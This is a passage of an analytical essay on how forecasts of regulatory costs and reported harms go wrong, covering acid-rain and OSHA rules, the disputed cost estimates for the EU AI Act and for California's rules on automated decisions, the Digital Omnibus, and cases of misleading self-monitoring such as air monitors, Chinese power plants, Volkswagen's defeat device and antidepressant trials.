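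Smith, Platt and Ellerman (1998), in *The cost of reducing utility SO2 emissions*, also reject the claim that the programme cost a tenth of what people had expected. They put the average cost at about $200 a ton, near the low end of the early forecasts. They also say that no initial estimate exceeded $1,000 a ton, which seems too strong because Burtraw cites a 1990 study that predicted a marginal cost of $1,935 if companies traded badly. The Edison Electric Institute, the power companies' trade association, helped to fund the paper, but Burtraw's independent analysis reaches a similar conclusion.

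Industry and government made competing forecasts for two earlier acid-rain bills. For a 1983 bill, an industry study predicted a cost of $11.5 billion a year and a government study $7.9 billion. For a 1986 bill, industry predicted $7.5 billion, while two government forecasts ranged from $3.4 billion to $6.2 billion. Congress passed neither bill, so nobody knows which forecasts were closer. Part of the 1986 gap may reflect an honest disagreement. The industry study assumed that power companies would bid up the price of low-sulphur coal. Under the 1990 law, they used more of it, but the price fell.

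The forecasts for vinyl chloride and coke ovens came from OSHA's consultants rather than from industry. Harrington and colleagues take the figures from earlier reviews. Vinyl chloride is a gas used to make PVC plastic, and in 1974 OSHA set a limit of one part per million in workplace air. One consultant called the limit infeasible. According to a later review by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the most credible forecast was a total cost of $1 billion, but industry spent $228 million to $278 million. Within a year of the rule, a company was selling a new process that removed the gas during production.

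In 1976, OSHA restricted toxic fumes from coke ovens, which bake coal into fuel for steelmaking. OSHA's consultant predicted that three steel companies would spend about $91 million to comply. They spent only $5 million to $7 million, according to a survey for the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, mainly because they had not fully complied. Harrington and colleagues judged that OSHA had underestimated the cost per unit of pollution removed.

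### Why forecasts turn out too high

When a regulation costs less than forecast, the usual explanation is innovation. When analysts first estimated the cost of phasing out chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, nobody could produce the substitute HFC-134a commercially. By the early 1990s, most new American car air conditioners used it. But the innovation that forecasters count on doesn't always happen. EPA expected fuel companies to produce large amounts of cheap ethanol from grasses and farm waste, and they did not, so its biofuel rule probably cost more than forecast.

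If industry's objections delay a rule for several years, engineers may find a cheaper way to comply in the meantime. The original forecast then looks exaggerated, even if it was right about the cost of complying immediately.

Fraas and colleagues found that a wrong baseline was the most common source of error, affecting 8 of the 13 rules. When OSHA limited workers' exposure to asbestos in 1972, its consultant doubled the estimated cost by assuming that exposures were much higher than they were. In the acid-rain case, railway deregulation made low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport. This and other outside changes would have cut emissions by about two million tons without the law. Burtraw reports a model that uses 1989 fuel prices and technology to estimate the programme's eventual marginal cost at $560 a ton. This is close to ICF's forecast, which suggests that EPA's figure was reasonable given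 what people knew in 1990.

When companies don't fully comply with a rule, its total cost falls, as it would if the rule were smaller. OSHA expected lead smelters and other plants to spend $150 million on equipment to clean their air. By 1994 they had spent only $20 million because they relied on hygiene and protective gear instead, and lead levels in the air were still above the limit.

Agencies also soften rules after forecasting their cost. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of 12 rules in which officials changed every rule to reduce its cost. Officials often make such changes in the last few days and may not update the forecast, though the evidence that this is common is mostly anecdotal.

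Some forecasts are too high even though nobody softened the rule or tried to mislead anyone. An agency that expects a lawsuit may deliberately estimate the maximum cost, to prove that firms can afford the rule even at that cost. A company may quote the price of standard equipment because it sees no point in designing something cheaper before the rule is final. Firms also complain loudly when an agency's estimate is too low, but nobody has much reason to complain when it is too high.

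Firms can inflate an agency's cost forecast by deliberately exaggerating the costs they report to it. EPA has used trade associations to collect cost figures, and its contractors often hire former industry employees to make the estimates.

The table shows what each main cause would do if nothing else went wrong.

| Why the forecast of total cost was too high | Actual unit cost | Actual harm prevented |
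|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen innovation | Below forecast | As forecast |
| Deliberate exaggeration | Below forecast | As forecast |
| Wrong baseline | As forecast | Below forecast |
| Incomplete compliance | As forecast | Below forecast |
| Softened rule | Depends on the change | Usually below forecast |

Researchers can detect a wrong baseline or incomplete compliance by measuring pollution and inspecting factories, and they can find a softened rule by comparing the proposal with the final text. But if a firm predicts a cost of 100 and spends 50, researchers cannot tell from the cost data whether it lied or later found a cheaper method. They would need evidence of what the firm knew when it made the forecast, such as records showing that it had already tested the cheaper method. Fraas and colleagues say that the motives of EPA's own officials are also impossible to test with the existing data.

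Comparing industry's forecast with an agency's for the same rule helps somewhat in detecting misreporting, because neither side could have foreseen the later innovations. But the two forecasts may differ only because they rest on different assumptions, such as the price of low-sulphur coal. Competing estimates of what AI laws will cost may differ for the same reason.

### Why an unbiased forecaster can look biased

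Simpson argues that the usual statistics would make even an unbiased forecaster seem to exaggerate. Suppose an agency forecasts a cost of 100 for each of ten rules, and eight turn out to cost 50 each and two 300 each. The total is 1,000, as forecast, so the agency was right on average. Yet it overestimated the cost of eight of the ten rules. The ratio of forecast to actual cost is 2 for the eight cheap rules and one-third for the two expensive ones, so the average ratio is (8 × 2 + 2 × ⅓) / 10 = 1.67. Someone who saw only these statistics might conclude that the agency exaggerates costs by two-thirds.

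The average ratio of forecast to actual cost can exceed one even without a few very expensive rules, because overestimates can raise the ratio without limit but underestimates cannot lower it below zero. In Simpson's example, a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150. The correct forecast is 100, and the average ratio is ½ × (100/50) + ½ × (100/150) = 1.33.

Simpson gives several reasons to expect that costs are skewed, with many low outcomes and a few very high ones. One is that total cost is the unit cost multiplied by the number of factories. If each is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum, the total will be below its average about 60% of the time. Harrington and colleagues found a much more lopsided result, 12 overestimates and two underestimates, so skew would have to be considerably stronger to explain it alone. It might be, since firms usually find a cheap way to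 comply but occasionally fail at great expense.

Simpson proposes a better test, checking whether actual costs rise one for one with forecasts across many rules. He found only 18 rules with usable figures for total cost. Actual costs rose by 0.95 for each 1 of forecast cost, with a standard error of 0.08, so he could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased. But the result is also compatible with a moderate bias. Eight of the rules were Dutch and came from a set of unusually accurate forecasts, and only one was from EPA. The published version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), warns against treating the failure to find bias as strong evidence that there is none.

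Individual forecasts were often far off, ranging from about a fifth of the actual cost to 11 times that cost. An agency that cut every forecast by the same percentage would make the ones that were already too low less accurate.

Simpson's test covers only regulators' forecasts. His argument about skew also applies to industry's forecasts, but skew is unlikely to explain 12 overestimates out of 12.

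### Which rules researchers study

Researchers study the rules for which they can find data, and these may not be typical. Eleven of the 28 studies in the review by Fraas and colleagues concern the acid-rain programme, largely because power companies must report detailed figures for each plant. Eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 study used trading or charges, although few regulations do. Regulators overestimated costs for at least seven of those eight. Harrington and colleagues suggest that economists like to study such rules because they favour the approach, and acknowledge that this may have biased their sample towards overestimates. Large errors may also attract more attention than accurate forecasts.

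Agencies have little reason to check their own forecasts, since the results may embarrass them. Several of the experts Harrington and colleagues consulted thought detailed evidence existed for particular rules, but the researchers could not find it.

A different kind of selection could hide exaggeration, because a forecast that blocks a rule never enters the data. Suppose ten proposed rules would each cost 30 and prevent harm worth 60. Firms forecast the cost correctly for five and claim that the other five would cost 90 each. An agency that believes the forecasts adopts only the first five. Researchers who later study the adopted rules will find that every forecast was accurate, although half of the original ten were three times the true cost.

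## Disputed cost estimates for AI laws

Most AI laws are too new for anyone to compare their forecast costs with actual spending, as economists have done for pollution rules. People who disagree about the cost of an AI law therefore argue about assumptions, mainly how many products or companies the law covers and how much of the required work companies would do anyway. Changing one of these assumptions can raise an estimate tenfold, even if no one misreports what a company spends.

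### The €31 billion estimate for the EU's AI Act

In July 2021, three months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation estimated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund.

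Mueller relied on a study by two consulting firms and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. The Commission paid for the study, according to CEPS's *Study to support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers replied in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had grossly exaggerated the cost.

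The CEPS researchers had estimated that compliance would add 17% to the cost of an AI system if the company did none of the required work already. They believe Mueller multiplied this percentage by the highest forecast of all AI investment from 2021 to 2025. His €31 billion total would imply a forecast of about €182 billion. But the Act's main duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that grades students or screens job applicants. CEPS assumed that these make up 10% of AI systems, and the Commission expected 5% to 15%. Even without the law, companies would do some of the required work, such as checking that their systems are accurate.

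The calculation is a multiplication:

cost = AI investment × share covered × 17% × share of the work that is new

| Share of AI investment covered | Share of the work that is new | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (Mueller's total) | 100% | €31 billion |
| 35% | 100% | €10.9 billion |
| 15% | 100% | €4.7 billion |
| 10% (CEPS's assumption) | 100% | €3.1 billion |
| 10% | 50% (for illustration) | €1.6 billion |

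Mueller defended his figure to Tech Monitor. He called the 10% assumption arbitrary and said the sectors on the high-risk list made up as much as 35% of the European economy. He added that vague definitions and regulators' power to extend the list would probably increase the share of systems covered. CEPS answered that the Act covers only particular uses within a sector. Even if Mueller was right about the 35%, the cost would be €10.9 billion, about a third of his headline figure.

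Mueller also asked why Europe needed the law if companies already did what it required. The Commission replied that it could not leave safety and fundamental rights to companies' goodwill. His question identifies a risk that reviewers will treat costs and benefits inconsistently. If 80% of companies already do the required work, the law's costs and benefits both come from the other 20%. A reviewer who excludes work companies already do from the costs must also exclude its effects from the benefits.

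Mueller also wrote that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS had estimated that a quality management system, a formal set of procedures for checking products, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. CEPS thinks Mueller reached his total by adding €330,000 and €71,400. A company would pay the €330,000 only once, and only if it had no such system. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that the figure came from an expert on medical devices and described a company with 100 employees, twice the size of the largest business in Mueller's example.

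According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff left the cost of a quality management system out of their own assessment because most AI companies already had one. The official figure is therefore too low for a start-up that has to build one. The €400,000 figure may be about right for such a start-up, but it is misleading as the cost for a typical company.

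Others used the high figure without these conditions. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, calculated that the cost would reduce profits by 40% at a company with sales of €10 million and a 10% profit margin. On CEPS's figures, this could be true only in the first year. After that, maintenance would take about 7% of profits.

Mueller may have made an honest mistake at first. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* also described the 17% as a share of total AI investment, and DataGuidance is a legal news service with no obvious reason to exaggerate. But Mueller stood by the €31 billion figure after the Commission had explained the problem, which was at least selective emphasis.

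### California's rules on automated decisions

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary*, from August 2024, estimated the first-year cost of a package of new rules at $3.5 billion. Of this, $2.0 billion was for yearly cybersecurity audits and $835 million was for the rules on automated decisions, such as using software to screen job or loan applicants.

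In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that relies on private donations, explains how the agency's economists reached these figures. After talking to people in industry, the economists estimated that a business would need 120 hours to prepare its first privacy risk assessment. Based partly on what industry experts had told them about the other rules, they estimated that the work on automated decisions would take 240 to 360 hours of programming. At $91.14 an hour, that is $21,874 to $32,810 per business.

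The cost estimate depended more on the number of businesses affected than on the hours. The privacy law covers 52,326 California businesses, but the economists did not know how many used automated decisions. They calculated the cost if 25%, 50% or 100% of the covered businesses did, which ranged from $358 million to $1.4 billion, and averaged the three results.

The California Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for business, commissioned a consulting firm's review, *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, in which Genest and Williams (2024) argued that the agency's figure was far too low. The agency had left out companies based in other states, but those that sell to Californians would also have to comply, and including them could add several billion dollars. It had also counted wages but not health insurance, pensions and overtime, which Genest and Williams thought would add more than $1 billion.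 They said the largest omission was the continuing cost of handling people who opt out of automated decisions, but they did not estimate it.

Genest and Williams's most convincing criticism concerned the benefits. The agency expected the rules to save businesses $66.3 billion in 2036 by reducing cybercrime. To forecast future losses, it divided the total percentage increase in past losses by the number of years, then compounded the result. The Chamber had an interest in finding fault with this method, but the method does overstate growth. Losses from one kind of email fraud had grown about 4.6-fold in seven years, or 24% a year. The agency's method gave 45% a year, which would have meant 13-fold growth over the same period. Genest and Williams corrected the growth rates and got savings of $6.7 billion, about a tenth of the agency's figure.

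The California Privacy Protection Agency's 2025 *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* forecast benefits of $111 billion in 2037. Over ten years, it expected benefits of $282 billion and costs of $4.8 billion. Cutting the benefits by 90% would still leave $28 billion. But the agency also multiplied reported losses by five to allow for unreported crime, and Genest and Williams called this multiplier highly questionable. Removing it as well would leave less than $6 billion, only slightly more than the costs. They also found no good evidence for the assumption that the rules would prevent 12.6% of losses. The agency left stronger privacy and less discrimination out of the total benefits because it could not put a value on them.

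The agency had rewritten the rules by the time of the final statement. National Law Review's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) reports that the agency expected the new draft to cut the first-year cost by 64%, or about $2.25 billion, and the cost of the rules on automated decisions by 83%. The new draft no longer covered software that helps a person make a decision, only software that replaces or substantially replaces the person. The agency also removed targeted advertising from these rules, along with a duty to check some systems for discrimination.

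Some of the 64% reduction reflects a change in timing, because businesses with sales below $100 million got until 2029 or 2030 to complete their first cybersecurity audit. But the estimated ten-year cost also fell, from about $10.8 billion to $4.8 billion, so much of the reduction was probably real. Because the two estimates cover different rules, and the actual cost of the original rules will never be known, the reduction does not show that the first estimate was too high or that the Chamber was wrong to call it too low.

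Rinehart's totals for California look much too high. Using the agency's figures, he estimates that the original rules on automated decisions would cost $18 billion to $28 billion over ten years. But $835 million in the first year and at most $250 million in each of the next nine add up to only $3.1 billion. His range is about nine times what the agency's figures imply, roughly the error he would make if he treated a ten-year total as the cost of a single year. This was probably an honest mistake, since he includes the figures readers need to spot it.

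### The US Commerce Department's reporting rule

In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies with very powerful AI models or computing clusters report to it every three months. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies would have to file the reports, and that these would take 5,000 hours a year in total. That is about 333 hours per company if 15 companies file, or 1,000 if five do.

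Rinehart recounts that three business groups, the US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, said the estimate was far too low. The head of Pundi X, which makes cryptocurrency payment systems, suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. At $100 an hour, roughly what California's economists assumed for lawyers, even the lower amount would pay for 5,700 hours, more than the department expected from all the companies together.

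Rinehart argues that official estimates systematically understate such burdens. He cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office found that many agencies relied on their analysts' personal judgement and had no consistent method. One agency had understated a burden by as much as $270 million, but another had overstated one by more than 12 million hours. The review is good evidence that the estimates are unreliable, but not that they are usually too low.

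As a further test, Rinehart asked three AI chatbots to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours.

| Estimate | Commerce rule, first year | California risk assessment, first year |
|---|---|---|
| Official | 333 hours | 120 hours |
| ChatGPT | 280 hours | 90–250 hours |
| Grok | 380 hours | 400–580 hours (with Claude) |
| Claude | 1,140 hours | 400–580 hours (with Grok) |

Rinehart concludes that the models consistently predicted much higher costs than the official figures. That is true of continuing costs in California, but for the first year of the Commerce rule, one model's estimate was below the official figure and another's was only 14% above it. Claude's estimate was four times ChatGPT's. Even agreement between the models would be weak evidence, because nobody has checked their answers against what companies spend. The models may just repeat what companies and law firms have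 written about the burden of regulation. The companies that make these chatbots were among those most likely to have to report under the rule, though nothing suggests that this affected the answers. Rinehart calls all these estimates "heroic" and treats the models' answers as a gut check.

President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the rule was final, so there is no record of actual spending to settle the dispute. The amounts were small anyway. At $100 an hour, the department's estimate of 5,000 hours a year comes to $500,000. If the true figure were ten times higher, 15 companies would each pay about $330,000 a year, a trivial amount for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model. A stronger objection to the rule would have to concern something other than cost, such as the risk of leaks.

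### Frontier developers

Advocates of regulation also have reasons to choose assumptions that favor their case. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that the strictest proposed EU duties for general-purpose models would cost developers between 0.07% and 1.34% of their investment in each model. The Future Society, a grant-funded non-profit, used the result to recommend stricter rules than negotiators were then considering.

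For a model trained with 10^24 operations, its researchers added three costs:

- €362,500 for internal testing, mostly the pay of five people for three months
- €101,162 for outside testing
- €360,000 for documentation and a quality management system

The total compliance cost is about €824,000, or 1.34% of an investment of €61 million. For a model trained with 100 times as much computing, the compliance cost rises to €1.4 million and the investment to almost €2 billion, so the share falls to 0.07%.

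The researchers were cautious in some ways, using San Francisco salaries and interviewing experts from leading AI companies. But they charged the full price of the chips to a single model, although developers can reuse chips. For GPT-4, they compared a compliance cost of about €1 million with an investment of €457 million, of which €413 million was hardware. If the hardware served four models, compliance would rise from 0.22% to about 0.7% of the investment, which is still small.

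More seriously, the estimate leaves out the cost of acting on the results. It covers testing and documentation, but if a test finds a dangerous ability, the developer may also have to retrain the model or delay its release. A delay of a few months could cost far more in lost sales than the test itself. Developers who call such rules expensive may be thinking mainly of delay.

The Future Society's figures are now mainly of historical interest because they describe models of GPT-4's generation and a draft that lawmakers later changed. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but in November the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) said there were still "no reliable calculations" of what the Act costs businesses.

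### The Digital Omnibus

The staff document accompanied the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. In the package, the Commission proposed to delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, most of which were due to begin in August 2026. The final amendment, in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

Companies had been asking for a delay. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association whose members include 108 large corporations and 41 national associations, called for one in *The Executive Brief* (2025) and put the cost of complying with the Act at €3.3 billion a year. It took this figure from the 2021 CEPS study and assumed that the Act would cover 10% of AI products. The figure is therefore an estimate for the original proposal rather than the law that companies now face.

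DIGITALEUROPE's figure is also hard to reconcile with the other estimates. Mueller forecast a cost of just over €10 billion a year by 2025 if the Act covered all AI. At 10% coverage, that would be about €1 billion, a third of DIGITALEUROPE's figure, so the two must differ in some other assumption, perhaps the amount of AI investment. The Commission's 2021 estimate was €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. The Commission assumed that companies already followed standard business procedures, which probably explains much of the gap.

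In March 2026, DIGITALEUROPE and dozens of other associations wrote to the lawmakers negotiating the amendment. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) said that a small or medium-sized company could face initial costs of €319,000, or €600,000 with certification and staff. The higher figure came from a study by the German AI Association, which represents AI companies, and the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), DIGITALEUROPE's director general wrote that the €600,000 included €300,000 in annual operating costs, so at least half of the "initial" cost recurs every year. The rest was more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel.

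The headline of Bonefeld-Dahl's article also repeated the €31 billion figure, more than four years after CEPS explained its flaws. The article gives no source for the figure, and an editor may have written the headline. Bonefeld-Dahl made a better argument by citing a manufacturer that built an AI camera to prevent false alarms on its production line, then abandoned it after studying the Act's requirements. A company that drops a project spends nothing on compliance, so the usual estimates leave out this kind of loss. But she did not name the manufacturer, so outsiders cannot check whether the Act was the real reason.

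The Commission's calculation of what the delay would save does not include these large figures. The Commission justified the delay by noting that the European standards bodies had missed their August 2025 deadline for the technical standards that help companies show compliance, and that many countries had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the Act. Companies named the missing standards as their main difficulty. These were reasonable grounds for more time, whatever the Act costs. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much the industry's figures influenced lawmakers.

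The Commission did use companies' answers to estimate the savings. It surveyed businesses that had promised to follow parts of the Act early, and received 44 replies. One question asked how much more compliance would cost without standards. A fifth of respondents said at least 80% more, 13% said 50% to 80% more, and 27% said 20% to 50% more. The other 40% gave no figure. From this the staff derived an average increase of 34%, and applied it to the 2021 estimate:

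0.34 × (€100 million to €500 million + €100 million) = €68 million to €204 million a year

To get the 34% average, the staff appear to have counted companies that gave no figure as expecting no increase. Leaving those companies out would raise the average to about 57% and the estimated savings to between €113 million and €340 million. So the staff chose a cautious method, but they had very little data. The exact percentages fit only 15 or 30 answers to this question, all from companies that the delay could benefit.

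The largest saving has even less evidence behind it. The Commission proposed to end companies' duty to make sure that their employees understand AI, and expected this to save €222.75 million a year. Commission staff reached that figure by assuming an average cost of €1,000 for each of 222,750 companies. In the survey, 36% of respondents had estimated their extra cost at between zero and €10,000, and others had estimated more. The Commission staff chose a much lower average because large companies were overrepresented and many businesses would train their employees anyway. Those reasons are sensible, but the €1,000 is still a guess, and the saving calculated from it makes up more than half of the estimated AI savings of €297 million to €433 million a year.

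The German AI Association's *Digital Omnibus on AI* cites the Commission's projected savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 as evidence of the regulatory burden. But that figure covers the whole package, including changes to data, privacy and cybersecurity laws. The AI changes account for at most about a third of the yearly savings.

The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were targeted and technical and left no real alternatives to compare. The Jacques Delors Centre, part of a Berlin university set up by a charitable foundation (the Hertie School), disputes this in *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026). The centre points out that the Commission counted savings but no costs. For example, the Commission estimated that companies would save €100 each, and €148,500 a year in total, if they no longer had to register systems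 they consider exempt from the high-risk rules. It did not estimate how much harder it would become for authorities to find systems that companies had wrongly exempted.

The staff document acknowledges that the delay could postpone the Act's protection of fundamental rights, and calls this proportionate, but does not quantify the harm that might occur in the meantime. The EU Ombudsman had already made a preliminary finding of maladministration in how the Commission prepared an earlier omnibus, on sustainability rules. The Commission plans to evaluate the AI Act in 2029. Some of the high-risk duties will have applied for more than a year by then, so the Commission could ask companies what they actually spent on compliance.

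## Understated harm in pollution and drug reporting

A cost-benefit review also needs a figure for the harm a rule prevents, and that figure often comes from those responsible for the harm. Power plants measure their own emissions, drug companies run the trials of their own drugs, and manufacturers pass on complaints about their own devices. Outsiders can rarely check what a company expects to spend, but they can sometimes measure the harm. Researchers have done so with satellites, road tests and government files. They have found gaps between the reports and their own findings, usually in the reporting company's favour, though few of their studies can prove that anyone meant to deceive.

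Understating harm can bias a review of a rule in either direction. Before the rule exists, firms that understate harm make it look less useful than it would be. Once it is in force, firms that break it but report compliance make it look more effective than it is. Suppose a rule would prevent 60 units of harm if every factory obeyed it. If the factories responsible for half of that harm only pretend to comply, the rule prevents 30 units, but a reviewer who relies on their reports will record 60.

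### Air monitors that miss the worst days

US law limits particulate matter, or fine particles, in outdoor air. The EPA decides whether each county meets the limits, but state and local governments run the monitors. If a county fails, its factories face stricter permits and it can lose federal approval for highway projects. Local officials therefore have much the same reason as a company to want low readings.

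Many of these monitors need someone to collect and weigh a filter, so the EPA lets them run only one day in six. It publishes the schedule in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning and estimates the particles in the air from their effect on sunlight. Between 2001 and 2013, pollution near 1,193 monitoring sites was on average 1.6% higher on days when the monitor was off. Pollution did not differ significantly among the five unmonitored days.

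Weather and working hours do not follow a six-day cycle, so they are unlikely to explain the gap. Zou found no gap around sites that monitored every day, where there were no unmonitored days to exploit, or around more than 800 monitors for other hazardous pollutants, most of which followed the same six-day schedule but had no legal limit to enforce. When local agencies retired 490 of the one-in-six-day sites, the gap in those places disappeared.

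The 1.6% gap is small, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends, but it varied with recent pollution. It was close to zero when a county's air had recently been clean, and above 7% when the previous month's pollution had exceeded the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. If pollution is 7% higher on five days out of six, a monitor that runs only on the sixth day understates the average by about 5.5%. A county with a true average of 15.8 would record 14.9 and meet the limit.

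The satellite data do not show who cut emissions on monitored days. Zou found some evidence that local governments helped. They issued public warnings about bad air, which ask people to drive less, about 10% more often on days when the monitors were running. The difference is only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, but it suggests that some officials took the monitoring schedule into account. The pollution gap between monitored and unmonitored days also tended to be larger in counties with many wood product manufacturers, which often run below capacity and can more easily postpone work.

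The monitors were accurate on the days they ran. The error came from treating those days as typical, which didn't require anyone to falsify a reading. Running about 600 of these sites every day would fix the problem fairly cheaply, at an extra $12 million a year. Sites that ran one day in three already showed no statistically significant gap.

Other monitors are supposed to run all the time, but each can typically miss up to 25% of its required readings in a quarter. The EPA ignores the missing days, which amounts to assuming that the air on those days was average. A local agency that expects high pollution on a given day can therefore gain by recording nothing, just as a developer can gain by not reporting a poor test score if the regulator then assumes an average one.

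Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether agencies did this. They began with a monitor on the roof of a fire station in Jersey City. In September 2013, officials closed lanes leading to the nearby George Washington Bridge for political revenge, causing days of traffic jams. The monitor recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. The monitor had stopped three days before the lanes closed, so the coincidence proves little by itself.

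The monitor's longer record is more suspicious. Local agencies issue pollution alerts when they forecast bad air, so Mu and colleagues used the alerts to identify days when officials expected high readings. From 2007 to 2014 the monitor captured 88% of its data on average, but the rate was 28 percentage points lower on alert days.

They then tested 1,359 monitors across the country. About 68 would look suspicious by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so the researchers compared each monitor's behaviour on real alert days with its behaviour on randomly chosen dates, and corrected for the number of tests. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. Monitors in counties already violating the limits were 64% more likely to be suspicious than monitors elsewhere in the same state.

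Using readings from nearby monitors, Mu and colleagues estimated what the suspicious monitors would have recorded on some of the missing days. Fine-particle levels would have been above 15 micrograms on 23% of those days, so most of them would have been unremarkable. EPA officials offered an innocent explanation, that local agencies take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare them for a pollution episode. The researchers replied that such maintenance, if it happened, made the monitors miss the peaks. The EPA can use their statistics to decide which monitors to inspect, but not to determine whether somebody switched a monitor off on purpose.

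Even when monitors run continuously, their readings can understate pollution, because local officials can choose to clean up mainly near the monitors. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* reports that when China automated its air monitors, local governments concentrated on the areas around them, and pollution there fell by 3.2% compared with other places.

### Emissions that outsiders could measure

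Chinese power plants measure the sulphur dioxide in their own chimneys, and many have to upload the readings to a public website every hour. On 1 July 2014 the government cut the legal limit from 400 milligrams per cubic metre to 200 in most of the country and to 50 in crowded, heavily polluted "key regions". *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the plants' readings with NASA satellite data, which plant managers cannot tamper with.

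The satellite cannot tell apart chimneys that are close together, so the researchers focused on 35 fairly isolated plants, each of which had at least half of the coal-power capacity within 35 kilometres of it. The table gives their results as percentages, converted from logarithms.

| Region | New limit | Change in plants' readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most regions | 200 | −28% | −19% |
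| Key regions | 50 | −40% | 0% |

The satellite also picks up sulphur dioxide from other sources, so it should show a smaller fall than the plants' instruments. When the researchers used only plants with at least 70% of local capacity, the satellite and the instruments showed almost the same fall in the less strict regions, about 24%. The satellite method therefore seems to work, which makes it harder to dismiss the lack of any fall in the satellite data for the key regions.

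A reviewer with only the plants' readings would conclude that the stricter limit had cut pollution more than the looser one, but the satellite readings suggest the opposite. By exaggerating the stricter limit's benefits, the plants' figures would also have made it look like better value than it was.

But the evidence for the key regions is thin. It consists of 190 monthly readings, which works out at about seven plants, and the satellite estimate is uncertain enough to allow for a fall of up to about 18%. Karplus and colleagues also note that plants may have moved production to dirtier units without monitors, in which case the monitors' readings would have been accurate but misleading. They found no sign that nearby factories had increased their emissions and so offset a real fall.

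Two other findings do suggest manipulation. Plants sometimes stopped reporting for a few weeks, saying their pollution controls were not working properly. In the key regions, plants reported much better compliance after these gaps than before, but little changed after similar gaps elsewhere. The penalties for falsifying data had also been lower than those for exceeding the limit, so a plant that could not comply had a reason to falsify its reports.

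But many plants reported their own violations. In the key regions, the share of hourly readings within the limit fell from 100% to about 50% when the new limit took effect. If every manager had felt free to invent numbers, the plants would presumably have reported compliance. Karplus and colleagues conclude that manipulation was far from universal and may have increased as compliance became more costly or difficult. Similarly, companies in trade disputes distorted their accounts more when they had more to gain.

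Volkswagen is a clearer case because the company admitted what it had done. Regulators test new cars in a laboratory with a fixed procedure. Volkswagen wrote software that detected the test and turned the pollution controls on, then switched them off in ordinary driving. The laboratory's readings were accurate for the test but understated what the cars emitted on the road. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars with this "defeat device" in the United States, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The main excess pollutant was nitrogen oxides, which damage health.

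Engineers at West Virginia University found the gap by testing the cars on the road, where they measured very different nitrogen oxide levels. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had commissioned the work. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014. By then the company had been selling the cars for years, and it kept using the software until its 2016 models.

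In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to three felonies, according to the US Department of Justice: conspiracy to cheat on the tests, obstruction of justice for destroying documents, and using false statements to import the cars. The penalties came to $4.3 billion, or about $7,300 for each car. The case shows that a company can deceive a competent regulator for years if it knows exactly what the test looks like, though we can't tell from one case how common such fraud is.

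### Drug trials in journals and in government files

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with clinical trials that the drug works. Doctors mostly learn about the same trials from medical journals. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA and journal accounts of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients.

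| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive despite the verdict | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials and concluded that 48 of them, or 94%, had positive results. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 trials, or 51%, had positive results. The articles also overstated the drugs' benefit by about a third. Researchers measure a drug's effect as the difference between the average results for patients on the drug and on a placebo, divided by the spread of results among patients. That figure was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. The drugs did still beat the placebo overall.

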